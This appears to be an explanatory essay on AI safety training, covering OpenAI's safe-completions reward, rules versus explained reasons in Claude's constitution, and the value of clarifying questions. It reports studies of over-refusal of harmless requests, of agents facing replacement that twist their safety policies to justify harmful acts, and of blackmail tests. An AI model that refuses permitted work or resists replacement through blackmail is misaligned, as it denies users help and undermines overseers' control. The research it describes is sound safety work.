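OpenAI used to train its models either to comply with a request or to refuse it, depending on what the user seemed to intend. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) shows how this could go wrong with two requests for the same details about igniting a material used in fireworks. OpenAI's o3 model fully answered the one that read like an engineering problem and refused the one that sounded slightly more suspicious. Because the response depended on wording, the model could refuse a hobbyist and give an attacker full details.

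For GPT-5, OpenAI switched to "safe completions", which judge the answer more than the request. The training reward for each answer is:

reward = helpfulness × safety

The reward multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score, each from 0 to 1. A detailed answer that clearly breaks the safety policy might score 1 × 0 = 0, a bare refusal 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and a safe overview with useful alternatives 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. This reward specifies what makes a good replacement for a dangerous answer, whereas a plain penalty on dangerous answers would leave the replacement to the model's existing habits.

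Human reviewers compared answers to 2,000 real prompts on illicit behaviour. One pair of models differed only in safety training, while o3 and GPT-5 Thinking also differed in many other ways.

| Model | Answers judged safe | Judged more helpful than its counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Test model, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Test model, safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

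The remaining failures were also less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, an automated grader rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. However, the test model with safe completions was slightly less safe when users made plainly malicious requests for help with illicit acts.

Yuan and colleagues also report large gains in helpfulness, as measured by automated grading. Part of these gains comes from the grading scale, which gives a bare refusal the lowest possible score, so the human reviewers' preference is better evidence.

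Multiplying the scores also has a drawback, because it pushes the model toward the most helpful answer near the edge of the policy. For example, an answer with a safety score of 0.9 and full helpfulness earns 0.9, more than a perfectly safe answer with a helpfulness of 0.6. If that edge is in the wrong place, the result is a nearest unblocked strategy. OpenAI's policy reduces this risk because its test is whether an answer would "materially lower the barrier to harmful action", which covers more than a list of forbidden topics could.

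Some later work improves a model's refusals without changing which requests it refuses. *ALTSTEER* (2026), for example, steers refusals toward explanations and constructive alternatives.

### Rules and reasons

A developer can also explain what a rule is for. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe how Anthropic wants its models to behave, and they generally prefer good judgement to strict rules. They grant that rules are more predictable, make violations easier to spot and make a model harder to manipulate. But rules can't anticipate every situation, and following one rigidly can defeat its purpose.

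Claude's constitution gives two reasons for explaining its rules. Claude is capable enough to use the explanations, as an experienced professional would, and unexplained rules may generalise badly. For example, a model that must always recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this doesn't serve the person, might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about helping. The constitution also treats excessive caution as having real downsides.

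It still keeps a few fixed bans, called hard constraints. One of them, Fortune (2026) reported, forbids giving meaningful help with a bioweapons attack. Askell and colleagues think firm rules make most sense when errors would have very serious consequences, when a model's judgement may not be robust enough, or when flexibility would encourage people to manipulate the model.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), researchers at Anthropic and in its fellowship programme, have since tested the claim about generalisation in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They first trained two copies of a model on documents that gave different reasons for the same preferences about cheese. The first copy's documents attributed the preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the second's to a liking for American things. They then trained both copies on the same examples, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie.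 Afterwards, the first copy favoured cheaper options in areas such as art and transport, and the second favoured pro-American positions in politics. The examples left open how far the preference should extend, so each copy extended it according to the reason it had been given.

They then compared three sets of guidelines built on the same five rules. One gave only the rules, one added reasons, and one added more detailed subrules. The last two were equally long, and all three used the same amount of training. Both additions reduced harmful behaviour in tests where an AI agent discovers that a company may replace it. The table shows how often the models twisted their own safety policies to justify a harmful action.

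| Guidelines | Qwen2.5 model | Qwen3 model |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with reasons | 2% | 0% |

In this experiment, giving reasons for a rule made a model less likely to argue its way around it, though one might expect reasons to give it more material for doing so. More detailed rules also helped, so the experiment doesn't support leaving the details out.

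Kutasov and colleagues found a similar benefit in the blackmail tests and two related ones. Training on examples in which the assistant only did the right thing lowered the rate of misbehaviour from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in those examples also discussed its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations in which the assistant advised users about their own dilemmas produced the same improvement, so the training carried over to situations unlike its examples. But when the researchers skipped a final step that rewrote this advice to fit the constitution better, misbehaviour rose from about 1% to 19%.

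These experiments measured whether models did harmful things, but not whether they refused harmless requests. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) provides some evidence about such refusals. Models whose safety training contained only the rationale for refusing complied with more harmless requests that looked harmful than models whose training also included the statement of refusal. This may be because a model can learn to give a stock refusal to any request that resembles a harmful one, whereas a rationale has to fit the particular request.

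### The price of asking

A system that is unsure how far a rule extends can ask. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to the designer to be essential, because a system that plans for the worst can't tell whether something unfamiliar is lava or gold. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) built on their model. But answering takes someone's time, so a question is worth asking only if it prevents a mistake worse than the lost time.

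Suppose the household assistant picks up a painted bowl after the owner has banned the mug from the dishwasher. Let *q* be the probability that the ban covers the bowl, *L* the loss if the dishwasher ruins it, and *w* the cost of washing it by hand for no reason. Without asking, the assistant can do no better than the cheaper of two risks. If the owner's answer would settle the matter, asking is worthwhile when:

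cost of asking < the smaller of *q* × *L* and (1 − *q*) × *w*

If *q* is 10%, a ruined bowl is as bad as losing 50 minutes, and washing by hand takes two extra minutes, the expected loss is 5 minutes from risking the bowl and 1.8 minutes from washing it by hand unnecessarily. A ten-second question is worth asking, but if asking means calling the owner out of a meeting, the assistant should wash the bowl by hand instead. There is little reason to ask when caution takes little effort. Questions are most valuable when both mistakes would be serious, or when one answer settles many cases, as the answer to "Does that go for everything hand-painted?" would.

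The owner also has to know the answer and be willing to give it honestly. That is a reasonable assumption in a kitchen, but less so for a chatbot deciding whether to explain how a computer virus works. The developer who wrote the rule isn't in the conversation, so the chatbot can only ask the user. Asking about the user's purpose helps least with the people the rule is meant to stop, because an attacker can simply claim to be a student.
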